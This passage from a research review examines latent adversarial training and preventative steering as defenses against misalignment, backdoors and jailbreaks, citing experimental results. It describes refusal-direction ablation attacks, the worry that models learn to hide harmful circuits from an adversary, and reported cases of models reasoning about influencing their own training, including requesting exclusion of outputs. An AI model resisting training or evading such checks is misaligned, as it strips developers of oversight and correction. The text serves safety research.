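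Suppose the bad data are easiest to fit when the activations have moved 5 units in the evil direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce this shift. If the trainer adds a vector that supplies the 5 units, fine-tuning does not push the weights to produce the shift, and it disappears when the trainer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 8 units, fine-tuning changes the weights to produce a shift of −3 units.

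*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four subtly harmful training datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned, separately for general questions and for questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steered | Narrow, ordinary | Narrow, steered |
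|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut general misalignment by 96.6% on average, but in three of the four sets it also stopped the model from learning much of the narrow behavior. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want a defense that leaves customers free to teach a model unusual behavior.

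Reinforcement learning on math problems raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering. With the evil vector added during training, accuracy ended at 66.0%, or at 38.3% with a stronger vector. This may be because supervised training supplies the right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the steered model has to find them itself.

The cancellation is often incomplete, and it can unintentionally affect other behavior. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy while adding the corresponding vector. The models showed the trait in 89% to 100% of cases without steering, and in 28% to 95% with the strongest steering.

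The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 91.2% to 6.3%, while hallucination stayed at 70%. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama-3.1-8B it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, but the changes from the hallucination vector are too large and consistent across models to dismiss. An agent that compensates for an edit along one direction evidently changes more than the behavior that direction is named after.

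If adding a bad direction during training makes a model better, subtracting it might make the model worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found this when fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. Subtracting a misalignment direction during training raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Random vectors of the same length didn't raise it. The pattern held in all three training runs at each size, which makes this the best evidence here that training compensates for a particular edit rather than for any disturbance.

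It doesn't always happen. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the larger model on insecure code, adding a misalignment direction during training made no difference, but the model hardly became misaligned without it either.

An agent can also get around an edit without directly canceling it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports experiments on models whose weights already contained a steering edit. Later fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where much of the original behavior came back. An experimenter who checks only the edited direction could therefore miss that the agent has found another way around the edit.

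A LAT adversary is harder to cancel than a fixed vector because it computes a new perturbation for each example and after each update. But a targeted adversary is still partly predictable. If it always pushes harmful prompts toward compliance, its perturbations may share a large component, which the agent can offset by shifting toward refusal on all prompts.

Suppose the agent refuses when an internal score is above 0. The score is 2 on harmful prompts, −4 on ordinary ones and −1 on harmless ones that sound dangerous. The adversary can lower the score by 3, so harmful prompts drop to −1 and the agent complies. Adding 2 to every score fixes this, because harmful prompts now score 4 and stay at 1 under attack. Ordinary prompts move to −2, so the agent still answers them, but the harmless prompts that sound dangerous move to 1, so the agent refuses them. The perturbed loss is low, and so is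 the clean loss if its data contain only ordinary prompts.

This would explain why the model that Merzouk and colleagues trained with standard LAT refused 99% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, though they didn't test the explanation. Measuring how similar the adversary's edits are across prompts would test it. If the edits mostly point the same way, a more varied adversary like that of Chen and colleagues should help.

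Another possibility is that the agent learns to treat the edit as a cue and behaves differently when it is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect with prompts instead of activations. Fine-tuning data led a version of GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with a system prompt that explained away the unusual behavior often removed the problem completely in tests without a prompt, but when the researchers restored the training prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler almost 100% of the time. A second training prompt gave different results, so this isn't a general rule. In LAT, the agent instead learns good behavior under the edit, and might show some of it only when its activations look edited.

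### Harder to attack, or safer?

The oldest version of this worry is in the comments on Jermyn's 2022 proposal, where Jozdien asked why the training wouldn't push the agent to make its internals "more encrypted", meaning that the harmful behavior stays but the Surgeon can no longer find the perturbation that triggers it. Such an agent would have a low perturbed loss but would be no safer.

Jermyn agreed that the training pushes toward internals that are harder to attack. He wondered whether training could reach encryption more easily than real robustness, which he hoped would look like an agent that recognizes a rogue thought and doesn't act on it. A follow-up comment pointed out that the switch counts as "encrypted" if it is even slightly too hard for the Surgeon to find, so a weak Surgeon might teach the agent to avoid easily identified circuits for deception instead of avoiding deception.

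Jermyn conceded that this could happen too. He thought a developer could make the Surgeon almost as powerful as they liked, and that the hard part was keeping it weak enough for a well-behaved agent to withstand. The commenter wasn't convinced that a Surgeon could be that powerful and still small enough for people to understand, and nobody in the thread settled the question.

Stephen Casper, who later led the first LAT experiments on language models, replied to Jozdien that in general the training wouldn't have this effect. He said an agent could actively cause it only if it knew and could manipulate its own activations. That would be a form of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it, and Casper thinks this would be very difficult for a model. He added that most formal accounts of learning don't treat a model's internals as part of the algorithm.

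This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will *deliberately* hide from the Surgeon, but Jozdien asked about optimization pressure, which doesn't require the agent to plan anything. Gradient descent changes a network's internals whether or not the agent has any information about them, and it can produce a network that resists one attack but no others.

Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include an extreme case, a network trained against the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The table shows the network's accuracy at the end of training.

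| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 75.4% |
| After the single-step attack used in training | 94.2% |
| After ten PGD steps | 1.5% |
| After a stronger version of PGD | 0.0% |

The network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, probably because the attack uses the correct label to choose its perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. LAT carries a similar risk if the adversary perturbs only harmful prompts.

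The constant-perturbation update does not reliably protect against this, even though it gives the agent no credit for a change that would make the next search fail. That credit belongs to the response term, which is zero almost everywhere for this single-step attack. Training the network to handle whatever this weak search found still left it with almost no resistance to a better search.

The obvious safeguard is to test the agent with attacks that differ from the one used in training. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with real prompts and found that LAT reduced the success of PAIR and prefilling on Llama-3-8B. Neither attack uses gradients, so the improvement can't come merely from making gradient searches fail. At least part of the robustness to jailbreaks therefore looks real. Researchers can't run this test for the failures that motivated LAT, because nobody can write the prompts that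 trigger them.

### Starting before deception does

Jermyn thought that encryption was unlikely in models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, since researchers have found rich conceptual structure in the layers of many kinds of model. He worried more about deceptive models, and concluded that LAT can't make a model safe once robust deception has developed, so the Surgeon has to force the agent to be safe before then.

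He suspected that early deception would be fairly simple. One part of the network would detect whether the model is in training, and a switch connected to it would turn good or bad behavior on. A Surgeon that found the switch early could expose the bad behavior in time for training to remove it. Later, the model might have used gradient hacking to make this structure harder to read.

A commenter noted that this assumes a model becomes slightly deceptive before it becomes very deceptive, and that more capable models might not follow this pattern. Jermyn accepted that this was an assumption, and thought a model assembled from pretrained parts could become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch. He also liked the commenter's suggestion of training the Surgeon alongside the agent, or giving the Surgeon more computation as the agent improves.

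The language-model experiments described so far don't follow Jermyn's schedule. They apply LAT to a finished model as a last stage of fine-tuning, so they can't show whether applying LAT early would prevent deception. They offer some hope for using it late, since Sheshadri and colleagues greatly weakened five existing backdoors. But nothing in those models was working to protect the backdoors, and in Casper and colleagues' experiments some trojans grew stronger.

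Recent models have made deliberate resistance less hypothetical. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, noticed that a model occasionally reasons about how its outputs might affect later training, for example that a misaligned action taken now could be reinforced and become more likely. They hadn't tried to elicit this, and it happened in tests that didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to exclude its outputs from training or give them a negative reward.

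This slightly weakens Casper's reply, which treats a model as something that training acts on, because these models reason about training as something they can influence. But Casper's condition was that the model knows and can manipulate its own *activations*. In the examples from Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model chooses its outputs, which is a different and probably much easier ability.

The difference matters because most LAT is supervised, so the agent never generates its own replies during training and can't steer the update by choosing what to write. In reinforcement learning, the agent does generate the training data, and a model that reasons this way could behave well under perturbation just to avoid being changed. Anyone who combines LAT with reinforcement learning should therefore read the agent's reasoning during training as well as its scores.

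Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a developer who follows Jermyn's advice would have to start LAT before that stage, rather than after it as developers do now. Højmark and Newman also recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training, not just in the final model.

### Refusal inside a trained model

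Abbas and colleagues provide some direct evidence about what LAT does to a network's internals by comparing three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained against perturbed word embeddings, and one trained with an untargeted adversary that edits the activations at layer 4.

Earlier work had found that chat models represent refusal largely along a single direction, so anyone who can edit the activations can remove that direction and get the model to comply. To find it, Abbas and colleagues took the average activations for 100 harmful instructions at layer 14 and subtracted the average for 100 harmless ones. If $\hat r$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, the attack replaces every activation vector $x$ with

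$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x),$$

at every layer and every token. If $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $\hat r \cdot x = 2$ and $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component left along $\hat r$.

Unlike the attack used in training, this one changes every layer instead of one and has no budget. The table shows each version's refusal rate on 520 harmful requests after the attack, for each model that supplied the direction.

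| Version attacked | Its own direction | The original's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding adversary | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When all three versions are attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refuses most often, although its lead over the embedding version is small enough to be chance. When each is attacked with its own direction, the LAT model refuses least often, because its direction makes a better attack, not because the model is weaker. The LAT model's direction works better than the original model's on all three versions, including the original.

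Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to attacks built from its own activations. Only the comparison with the embedding version clearly supports this, because the 3.5-point gap from the original is within the margin of error for 520 requests.

The researchers also examined how the activations differ between harmful and harmless instructions. In the LAT model, the strongest direction accounts for 54% of the variation in these differences and the second for another 20%. The figures are 49% and 5% in the original model, and 44% and 5% in the embedding version. LAT therefore concentrated the difference in two directions, though the researchers had expected it to spread out.

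This is the opposite of what encryption would predict. If a model had learned to hide its refusal mechanism from the adversary, simple averaging shouldn't find a refusal direction, let alone one that works on other models. LAT did make harmful and harmless instructions harder to tell apart in plots of several layers' activations, which hints at hiding. But the adversary edited layer 4, so some disruption near that layer is unsurprising.

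The results fit better with an agent that has learned to produce a stronger refusal signal, which would help the signal stay above the threshold when an adversary pushes it down. A stronger signal would be easier to extract and would leave a cleaner direction. It would also fit the refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in Merzouk and colleagues' test, though that test used a different model and a targeted adversary. Abbas and colleagues prefer a related explanation, that the perturbations teach the agent a more comprehensive representation of refusal by exposing it to a wider range of states. Measuring how far harmless prompts move along the refusal direction during training could separate the two explanations, because only a general lean toward refusal would move them.

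A second strong direction might also be a partial backup, so that removing one direction leaves some of the refusal mechanism intact. That would explain why the LAT model does slightly better than the others against the same attack. Removing both directions at once would test this.

All of this evidence comes from one old model, with one training run for each method. It also concerns refusal, which a chat model displays whenever someone makes a harmful request. The encryption worry is about behavior that the model doesn't display during training, and a developer can't average the activations for that behavior without first finding a prompt that causes it. A model with a planted backdoor would allow a closer test, because the experimenter knows the trigger and the adversary doesn't. After LAT, the experimenter could use the trigger to check whether the backdoor's direction has faded or has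 only become harder for the adversary to reach.
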